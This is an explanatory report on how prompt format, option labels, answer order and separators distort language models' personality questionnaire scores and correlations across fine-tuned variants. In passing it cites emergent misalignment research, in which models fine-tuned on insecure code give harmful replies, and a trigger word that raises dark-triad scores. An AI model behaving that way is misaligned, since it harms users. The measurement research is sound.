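# How prompt format can make a language model's questionnaire scores move together

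## Questionnaires, fine-tuned variants and method factors

To describe how a language model tends to behave, researchers often give it a personality questionnaire written for people. Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the traits that personality psychologists use most widely: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and distress). The model rates a series of short statements, and the researchers combine its ratings into one score per trait. They use the scores to compare models, or to track one model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts.

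Suppose a model scores 4.5 out of 5 on agreeableness and conscientiousness and 1.5 on neuroticism. After fine-tuning, the first two scores fall to 3.8 and neuroticism rises to 2.2. We can't tell from these scores alone whether fine-tuning changed three traits or a single habit of answering. A change in habit could produce all three shifts, because if the ratings depend less on what each statement says and fall more often near the middle of the scale, high and low scores both move toward 3.

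*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports measurements close to this example. It compares one fine-tuned model with and without an invented trigger word in its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With the word present, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell while neuroticism and extraversion rose. Because both prompts went to the same fine-tuned model, the comparison does not show a change from the base model. Drift toward the middle of the scale cannot fully explain the results, because the same word raised scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy from low to near the top of the scale. Telling the two accounts apart in general requires knowing how a score is produced.

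### From a prompt to a trait score

Each statement in a questionnaire, called an item, reaches the model inside a longer prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built their prompts from an opening instruction, the item, and a closing list of the possible answers. For a chat model, software usually wraps the prompt in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Many researchers put every item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, as Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

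The format of a questionnaire prompt is everything in it that can change without changing the question's meaning: wording, instruction, option labels, answer order, separators and chat template. Here is one item in two formats.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rate how accurately the statement describes you. | How well does this statement describe you? Choose one option. |
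| Item | I worry about things. | I worry about things. |
| Options | 1 = very inaccurate, up to 5 = very accurate | A = very accurate, down to E = very inaccurate |
| Answer for "moderately accurate" | 4 | B |

A respondent who reads for meaning gives matching answers in both columns, but a language model receives two different strings of text, and nothing in the input separates the statement from its format. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) add in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt is the measuring instrument and, when it describes a persona to play, also part of the respondent. In most of the 13 small models they tested, new option labels or a reworded instruction changed the answers more than a paraphrase of the item did.

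The readout is the way researchers take an answer from the model. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers can look up the probabilities of the option labels. If "3" has probability 0.1, "4" has 0.6 and "5" has 0.3, the most probable answer is 4 and the average answer is 4.2. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options by probability, whereas Schwager and colleagues kept the whole distribution. Researchers can also let the model write its reply and extract the rating from the text. Earlier work cited by Schwager and colleagues found that the first-token probabilities do not always match the answer the same model then writes, so a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version needs the same readout for both.

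An item's keying determines how its rating counts toward a trait score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement lowers it. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers subtract each reverse-keyed answer from 6, then average all the items for the trait. A model that answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second gets (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. A model that agrees with both items, answering 4 each time, gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

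### Why researchers correlate scores across variants

Training a model on narrow material can change its behaviour well beyond that material. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also give harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) reports a similar effect on personality scores, where fine-tuning the early model GPT-2 on text selected for one Big Five trait also changed its scores on others. A single overall score cannot show whether such changes share a common cause or are separate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles.

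A common approach is to train several variants, which are fine-tuned versions of a base model, and treat each one as a respondent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six datasets. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes eight kinds of variant and their untuned baselines, each of which answered the same questionnaires five times. Researchers can plot agreeableness against neuroticism, with one point per variant, and compute a correlation.

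In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of "junk" and control posts from Twitter/X, in two series of five mixtures each. In the series that defined junk by popularity and shortness, variants with lower agreeableness had higher neuroticism, with a correlation of about −0.89 when computed from the published scores. In the series that defined junk by the quality of the content, the correlation was about −0.35. Conscientiousness hardly moved in either series. The variant trained only on popular junk scored 28.7 out of 100 on neuroticism, above its control variant (24.2) but below the original model (33.5), so the direction of the change depends on which of the two is the baseline. Five points on a graded scale of junk are far too few to establish a general link between traits.

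A correlation across variants describes which scores tend to change together after the same training runs, whereas a correlation across people describes how traits go together in separate individuals. The variants share almost all of their history, and the spread among them depends on which datasets and settings the researchers chose. A different selection of datasets could therefore give a different correlation even with the same base model and questionnaire. It is also unsettled what should count as an individual. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 separate models as one respondent and compared them with 20,993 people, but they say that what constitutes an individual model is an open question. Serapio-García and colleagues instead correlated scores across 1,250 combinations of persona description and instruction within one model, which measures differences between prompts rather than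 between variants.

There is a deeper assumption behind both kinds of correlation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) sets it out with a simple measurement model,

X = λW + ε,

where X stands for the answers, W for the underlying traits, λ for the strength with which each trait shows up in each answer, and ε for noise. Comparing respondents by their scores requires the same λ for all of them. Psychologists test that requirement in people, and the paper argues that it may fail for language models. In these symbols, the puzzle of the three shifted scores is whether fine-tuning changed W or λ.

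*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six pre-trained models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been fine-tuned to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five scores correlated more strongly with their scores on a separate self-regulation questionnaire. Han and colleagues interpret this as a more coherent profile. But a habit of choosing the more flattering answer on both questionnaires would also strengthen these correlations, so the increase doesn't settle which explanation is right. Their behavioural tests give some reason to doubt the profile. Only about 24% of the associations between trait scores and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

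### Campbell and Fiske's comparison

Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test is a "trait-method unit". Its scores differ between respondents partly because of the trait and partly because of the method used to measure it, such as a peer rating or a word-association test. A study with only one trait or one method cannot separate the two contributions. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

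The matrix below is invented and assumes many variants, two traits, and two formats as the methods. In every score, the trait accounts for 30% of the variance between variants, the variant's reaction to the format for 50%, and noise for 20%. The traits themselves have a correlation of one third. The values in brackets are correlations of a score with a repeat of itself.

| | Agreeableness, format 1 | Conscientiousness, format 1 | Agreeableness, format 2 | Conscientiousness, format 2 |
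|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, format 1 | (0.80) | | | |
| Conscientiousness, format 1 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Agreeableness, format 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Conscientiousness, format 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske required that the same trait, measured by different methods, correlate clearly above zero. Here that value is 0.30. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and it does, since that is 0.10. The matrix fails their next requirement, that the same trait across methods correlate more highly than different traits within one method. Agreeableness in format 1 has more in common with conscientiousness in format 1 (0.60) than with agreeableness in format 2 (0.30). Someone who had used only format 1 would see 0.60 and conclude that the two traits are closely tied. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.60 gives the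 part that comes from sharing a format, 0.50. (A last requirement, that the traits show the same pattern of correlations in every part of the table, needs at least three traits.)

Such failures were common in the older literature. In 1934 data that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Recent work on personas that language models simulate has better results, though the same requirement was again the hardest to meet. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), 99% of 360 tests showed positive agreement across methods, but only 71% showed more agreement for the same trait across methods than for different traits within a method.

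The shared component in the invented matrix is a method factor, a source of score differences that comes from how traits are measured and affects all traits measured that way. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) defines it as an interaction between respondent and method. If letter labels lowered the agreeableness and conscientiousness scores of every variant by 0.3, the averages would change but the correlations would not. A method factor arises only when the labels lower some variants' scores more than others'. This report calls that difference the variant-by-format interaction.

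This comparison is limited because two formats of one questionnaire share the items, the scale and the model, whereas Campbell and Fiske wanted methods as independent as possible. If a variant tends to agree with items in both formats, that tendency also raises correlations across formats and can be mistaken for a trait. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that raw correlations also mix measurement error with real relations and that Campbell and Fiske's original procedure has no formal significance tests. Correlations are also very uncertain when there are few respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations as large as 0.53 between the scales of two questionnaires across 25 models, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

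### Noise, response bias and format sensitivity

"Unreliable answers" can mean three things, each with a different effect on a correlation. The invented answers below come from models with the same low level of neuroticism. Each model rates both items three times in each format, with all labels converted to a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

| | "I worry about things", format 1 | "I worry about things", format 2 | "I keep my cool", format 1 | "I keep my cool", format 2 | Neuroticism score, format 1 / format 2 |
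|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2 / 2 |
| Random noise | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 5, 4 | 2 / 2 |
| Directional response bias | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Format sensitivity | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 / 3 |

Random noise is variation between repeats of an identical prompt. It weakens correlations between traits, but it averages out over many repeats. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and setting it to zero removes the noise that comes from sampling.

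A directional response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or with one label, whatever the item says. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested were so biased that they gave the same number to every item of a 300-item inventory. Repetition does not reduce such a bias. The bias cancels in the table only because one item is forward-keyed and the other reverse-keyed. With the worry item alone, the biased model would score 3.

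Format sensitivity is how much the answers change when only the format changes. The model in the last row gives the same answers every time within each format, so a researcher who repeated format 1 a hundred times would not detect its format sensitivity. Whether an effect appears as response bias or format sensitivity depends on the study design. A preference for the label "A" biases the answers in a constant direction as long as "A" always means "very accurate", but it becomes a visible format effect when "A" is assigned to a different answer.

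Fine-tuning can alter more than one of these at once. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4o while it played 100 different personas. The model chose an endpoint of the scale in 29.8% of its answers before fine-tuning, 27.1% after training on secure code and 60.4% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers to the same item also became less stable after both kinds of training, especially with insecure code. This instability is noise in the sense used here. The shift to the endpoints is a change in how the model answers the whole questionnaire, but it doesn't establish a directional bias because the percentages combine both ends of the scale. Testing format sensitivity would require presenting the same items in other formats.

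Giving every model the same prompt does not replace that test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions, using identical plain prompts without a chat template. Agreeableness and two scores for prosocial values rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. Because the prompts were identical, a difference in format cannot explain the rise, but it could still arise because the two versions react differently to that format.

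## Which prompt details change questionnaire answers, and by how much

Researchers have tested language models with the same questionnaire in several formats since at least 2023. They have mostly tested models as their developers released them, and rarely fine-tuned variants of one model. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompts that other research groups had used for personality tests and gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 items with each prompt. The first prompt lists the answers from (A) to (E), the second numbers them from 1 to 5, and the third asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree) without listing the answers in between. Each prompt also had a version with the scale reversed. The table gives ChatGPT's average scores for four of the six versions.

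| | Lettered answers | Numbered answers | Number only | Number only, reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

From the first column to the third, every score falls by between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Neuroticism falls with the rest, although in people it usually correlates negatively with the other four traits. The scoring may partly explain this, because Gupta and colleagues do not describe subtracting the answers to reverse-keyed items, and without that step a general shift toward agreement would raise every trait score. In their data, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items when the lettered answers were reversed, which is consistent with this explanation.

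These scores come from one model under several prompts, so they do not show a correlation across variants. The three prompts differ in wording, labels, punctuation and item position, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

### Measuring how far an answer moves

Schwager and colleagues tested combinations of prompt components to separate their effects. They used 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, while playing five different personas. For every persona and item, the researchers prepared five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the option labels, then combined them in every possible way. This produced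 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts that should all produce the same answer.

They compared the answers as probability distributions, using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of scale steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here is an invented example with two prompts.

| Probability of answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
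| First prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Turning the first row into the second requires moving a probability of 0.2 from 5 to 4, 0.4 from 4 to 3, and 0.1 from 3 to 2, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 scale steps. The average answer falls by the same amount, from 4.2 to 3.5, because all the movement is in one direction. If one prompt instead made a model always answer 3 and another made it answer 1 or 5 with equal probability, the average would stay at 3 but the distance would be 2. The average answer never moves by more than the distance, but it can move by less. A trait score can move less still if the shifts on different items cancel.

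On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between a model's answers across all pairs of equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 steps for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. It was higher on the Short Dark Triad for 12 of the 13 models. Larger models gave steadier answers in only some families. The average distance fell from 1.05 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.58 in the largest, and from 0.82 to 0.58 in the Llama family, but the smallest Ministral and Gemma models were steadier than the larger models in their families.

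A small effect from a single component doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust to it. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted when most of the components changed, yet its total distance was 0.82, nearly all of it due to option labels. The persona also had almost no effect on its answers. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the model was failing to process those parts of the prompt, not that it was robust to them. Similarly, a fine-tuned variant that stops reacting to format may have stopped reacting to the items as well.

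Whether half a step is a lot depends on how far the answers move when they ought to. In this design they ought to move when the persona changes. The researchers therefore calculated what share of the variation in answers each component explains, and combined these shares into the artifact share of explained variation:

artifact share = F / (F + P)

The artifact share is F / (P + F), where P is the share of the variation that the choice of persona explains and F is the sum of the shares for the four components that should make no difference. If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the other four together explain 30%, the artifact share is 30 / 50 = 60%. On the Big Five Inventory, the artifact share exceeded 50% for most models and most items, and for some items it did so even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share between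 80% and 100% in most models.

These percentages are specific to this set of prompts and personas. One persona is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives a model little basis for rating an item about being cold and aloof. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that personas with clearer traits might have produced a smaller artifact share. Five fine-tuned variants could also differ from one another either more or less than these personas do. Much of the variation remained unexplained because the prompt components interact. For example, the effect of a new label depends on the instruction that comes with it. Testing each component once, with everything else fixed, would miss these interactions.

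### Item wording and task instructions

The item paraphrases were small edits, such as "Has a lot to say" for "Is talkative". In most combinations of model and item, rewording the item or the persona description changed the answers least. Qwen3-14B was an exception because, unlike the smaller Qwen models, it was more sensitive than average to item wording.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a larger effect of wording. In three models, scores from an ordinary personality questionnaire changed markedly when the questions were rewritten. The paper describes these rewrites as aggressive, which may explain the larger effect. It also proposes a rival method, based on a model's internal activations, and uses the questionnaire as the baseline that method was meant to beat.

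Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) included larger models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, testing open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (25 models according to the abstract, 23 according to the methods section). They set the temperature to zero in the main experiments, which rules out sampling noise. In their main test, each model answered the same questionnaire in 250 random item orders, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. Reordering the items moved personality scores by 20% of the scale on average, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking each item in a fresh conversation avoids this particular effect.

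Tosato and colleagues then compared paraphrased items with a baseline of items that were only reordered. In 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, answers varied less with paraphrasing than with reordering alone, which fits what Schwager and colleagues found. Paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering in the four larger models tested. Four models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that wording matters least at every size.

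The instability does not seem to come from giving a language model items written for humans. Tosato and colleagues rewrote such items to suit a model, changing "Is talkative" to "I generate lengthy, detailed responses". Answers to the adapted questionnaires varied more than answers to the originals.

In most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested, changing the task instructions or the option labels affected answers more than paraphrasing did, and the Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions. One instruction was to pick the option that shows how accurately a statement describes the model, and another was to rate how much the model agrees with the statement. The five instructions came from published studies or followed their designs, so readers of this literature will encounter the same differences.

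The instructions differ in content and order as well as phrasing. Some put the item before the list of answers, and others put it after. One tells the model to make its best guess if unsure. Another includes a sample question about liking to spend time with others, which is close to an extraversion item. The study compared whole instructions, so it does not show which part of an instruction produced the measured effect.

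### Option labels

Changes to the answer labels are easier to interpret because labels have no psychological content. Schwager and colleagues replaced the numerals 1 to 5 with capital letters, lowercase letters, Roman numerals or the arbitrary codes x1 to x5, and kept the meaning and order of the answers the same. The Llama models were the most sensitive to this change.

Confusion about which answers are valid cannot account for the whole effect of changing the labels. Most of the models gave 10% to 15% of their probability to tokens that were not valid answers, and two Ministral models gave more than 30%. The researchers removed this part and rescaled the rest to add up to one. But Qwen3-8B gave only 0.1% to invalid tokens and Qwen3-14B only 2.2%, and their average distances were still 0.63 and 0.58 steps. A separate objection remains, that reading answers from token probabilities exaggerates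 a model's sensitivity.

The form of the reply also matters in much larger models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. One version of each prompt asked for the number of the chosen answer, such as "2", and the other asked for its text, such as "Rather important". Both versions contained the same numbered list of answers, yet all five models' answers changed significantly.

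### Answer order

Khan and colleagues also reversed the scale. One prompt numbered the answers to a question about the importance of religion from 1 = "Very important" to 4 = "Not at all important", and the other numbered them in the opposite order. They converted all answers to a common scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effect with differences between people in 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on the four-point scale. Reversing the scale or changing the form of the reply often shifted answers by more than that. A study that places a model closer to one country than to another could therefore reach a different result if it reversed the scale.

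The direction of such an effect can differ between models. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, gave the Beck Depression Inventory to a Qwen model, a Llama model and GPT-4o mini, and collected 5,250 responses from each. Each of the inventory's 21 questions has four answers, numbered from 0 to 3, with higher numbers indicating more severe symptoms. The researchers also used an inverted version, in which higher numbers indicated milder symptoms, and converted those answers back before scoring.

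In the normal version, Qwen scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range of a mild mood disturbance, and Llama in the range of moderate depression. Inverting the answers lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama enough to change their severity category, whereas Qwen's score rose slightly, so how the models compare depends on the version. A method factor requires unequal effects of this kind, although these are three separate models and not variants of one.

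The scores from Gupta and colleagues suggest that reversing the meaning of a scale can have little effect on the numbers a model chooses. With their third prompt, ChatGPT's openness score was 2.57 when 1 meant "agree" and 3.60 when 1 meant "disagree". For each of the five traits, the two scores add up to between 5.90 and 6.17. Reversing a five-point scale turns an answer of x into 6 − x, so the sums would be close to 6 if ChatGPT gave much the same numbers whichever end of the scale meant agreement.

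Gupta and colleagues support their conclusion with 30 significance tests per model. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of the tests, and the Llama 2 models' scores did in 19 to 26. But as the paper describes them, half of the tests compare the three original prompts with one another and half compare the three reversed prompts, so they are better evidence about the choice of prompt than about the order of the answers.

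Shuffling the answer options at random is a harsher test than reversing them, because the options no longer follow the order of the scale. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study by Coda-Forno and colleagues that shuffled the options in an anxiety questionnaire and also used alternate forms of the questionnaire. Reliability was acceptable for 6 of the 12 models.

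All the reversals described here changed the answers' labels and positions together. When "Very important" moves from 1 to 4, it also moves from the top of the list to the bottom. A preference for the label "1" would therefore produce the same result as a preference for the first position. Separating them requires varying labels and positions independently. Schwager and colleagues changed the labels while keeping the order fixed, so their study isolates the effect of labels but doesn't measure the effect of order.

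It is also unclear how much of this is specific to language models. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which people's personality scores hardly changed when the answer options were reordered. Schwager and colleagues cite survey research in which order did affect people's answers, and note that their own study had no human comparison group.

### Separators and spacing

The smallest prompt changes keep every word in place or replace only one. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, made sensitivity to such changes widely known. It concerns accuracy on tasks with right and wrong answers, and Tosato and colleagues cite its finding of a gap of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompts. The sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning.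 How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. This finding matters most for comparing models, because a single format may not affect them all in the same way.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, converted 39 psychological questionnaires into 693 statements and asked 17 models whether they agreed with each one, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. The baseline prompt put the statement, the question and the word "Answer:" on separate lines. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same after one small change to the prompt, for four models that almost always gave a valid answer.

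| Change to the baseline prompt | BLOOMZ 560M | Llama 2 7B Chat | FLAN-T5 XL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One space instead of a line break after the last colon | 66% | 77% | 100% | 93% |
| "Response:" instead of "Answer:" | 98% | 67% | 99% | 95% |
| "//" instead of line breaks between the parts | 36% | 66% | 96% | 93% |
| "###" instead of line breaks between the parts | 90% | 85% | 98% | 91% |

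Putting double slashes between the parts of the prompt changed nearly two thirds of BLOOMZ 560M's answers. Using "Response:" barely affected that model but changed a third of the answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 was more stable, but it still reversed between 5% and 9% of its answers to statements that had not changed. A single space after the last colon had a larger effect on Falcon 7B, cutting its rate of valid answers from 100% to zero.

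Shu and colleagues also negated the statements, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing, which should reverse the answer. Most models often failed to switch between "yes" and "no". A model can therefore fail to respond to a negation even though it responds to meaningless changes in punctuation.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more recent figures for separators in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They put several solved questions before the one to be answered and varied the character between those examples, such as a comma or a line break. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 30 characters was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o had the widest gap, from 78.6% correct with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

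The gap between the best and worst characters exaggerates the typical effect. GPT-4o's average accuracy over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most characters lowered accuracy far less than the question mark did. The study also measures whether models answer correctly, and a personality item has no correct answer. Many questionnaire prompts also contain no solved examples, so they have no characters separating them. The results show that a single character can still change the accuracy of large, fairly recent models, but not how far it would move a trait score.

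### Larger models and disputed equivalence

Most of the detailed measurements come from small open models, partly because Schwager and colleagues needed full access to the answer probabilities. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4 on a five-point scale. The opinion-survey results cover five large models from 2024 and early 2025.

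In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated runs in one language agreed closely, and the researchers could recognise most models from their answers. Switching the language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others. GPT-5.4's scores changed least, while those of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and the two Gemini models changed more.

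The language also affected how often the models gave a valid answer. They left 17.2% of the items without one in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and for Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Two trait scores may then be based on different sets of items, which is another way format can alter a comparison. Shao and colleagues also compared alternative prompts and concluded that the profiles depend on context, even though repeats of one prompt agreed closely.

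Translation is a much larger change than a new label, and it may slightly alter an item's meaning. The same doubt applies to other comparisons in this literature. Schelb and colleagues gave models a version of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several, and retold it as an aeroplane crash. Qwen 2.5 72B chose to intervene in every response to the trolley story and in 45.6% of responses to the crash story. A reader could reasonably see a moral difference between the stories, though the researchers treat them as equivalent.

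Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. On a four-point scale without it, the model favoured some countries over others. Removing the neutral option clearly changes more than the format, because the model can no longer give the answer it would otherwise have chosen.

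Schwager and colleagues respond to doubts about whether their prompt variants are equivalent by pointing to which components had the largest effects. The persona descriptions, which they reworded themselves, are the variants most open to dispute. One of them turns a habit of putting off financial reviews into "financial struggles". Yet persona wording was among the components that moved the answers least, while option labels, whose equivalence is hard to question, were among those that moved them most. This argument is convincing for labels but weaker for instructions. The researchers also regard instructions as equivalent almost by definition, but a sample question about enjoying company could influence how a model rates its own extraversion.

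## Why a label or position can decide an answer

Option labels have no psychological content, yet Schwager and colleagues found that they often moved answers more than a reworded item did. A small numerical model shows how this can happen, and why the same label can matter a great deal for one item and hardly at all for another. Suppose that a language model gives each answer option a score with three terms:

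score = content + label + position

The content term is higher the better the option fits the item. The label term is the model's preference for the symbol in front of the option, such as "A", and the position term is its preference for a place in the list, such as the top. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(option i) = exp(score i) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + …]

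This is only an illustration. Language models apply a softmax in their last step, but their design doesn't separate the effects of content, label and position, and these effects may not simply add up.

With two options, the probability of each depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose content favours "disagree" by 0.4, label A adds 1.0 to an option's score, and position has no effect. When "agree" carries label A, its score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 higher than that of "disagree", so its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.65. When the labels swap, its score is 1.4 lower than that of "disagree", and its probability falls to 0.20. The table adds a case where content favours neither option and one where it has a strong effect, with the same label bonus of 1.0.

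| How far content favours "disagree" | Probability of "agree" labelled A | Probability of "agree" labelled B | Probability of choosing A, averaged over both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.52 |

The label decides which answer is more probable when the content margin is 0.4, but when the margin is 4, the probability of "agree" stays below 0.05 under either label. A question about the capital of France probably resembles the bottom row. Many personality items probably resemble the upper rows, because a bare prompt gives a model little basis for answering that it worries or that it doesn't.

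The model also shows how fine-tuning could change format sensitivity without creating a new label preference. If training reduced the content margin from 4 to 0.4 and left the label bonus unchanged, swapping the labels would move the probability of "agree" by 45 percentage points instead of 4.

### A census survey for language models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for label and order preferences. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and read each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

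They first looked at how evenly each model spread its probability over the answer options. People in the US split almost evenly on the question about their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. Each model spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other. The spread depended much more on the model than on the question. Among models without instruction tuning, larger ones spread their probability more evenly.

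To find out why, the researchers permuted the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that every answer appeared next to every letter. A model that attends only to content would then choose A with a probability of 1/k on a question with k options. The researchers defined A-bias as the difference from that value:

A-bias = P(choosing A) − 1/k

All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

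In that design, A always came first, so a further experiment on five older model families assigned letters and positions independently. Letter bias and position bias were both statistically significant on most questions, but letter bias was more common, and position bias declined more as models got larger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models choose "A" more often because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models tended to choose "I".

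They also tried letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N. Letter bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias grew. The simple model may explain why. Suppose content is neutral and the first position carries a bonus of 0.5. If one letter also carries a bonus of 3, the model picks the first option 52% of the time on average, because the letter bonus usually outweighs the position bonus. Without the letter bonus, it picks the first option 62% of the time. A strong letter bias can therefore hide a weaker position bias, so neutral labels alone do not remove the effects of format.

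Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders of the options. After this adjustment, base models of every size gave almost equal probability to all the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

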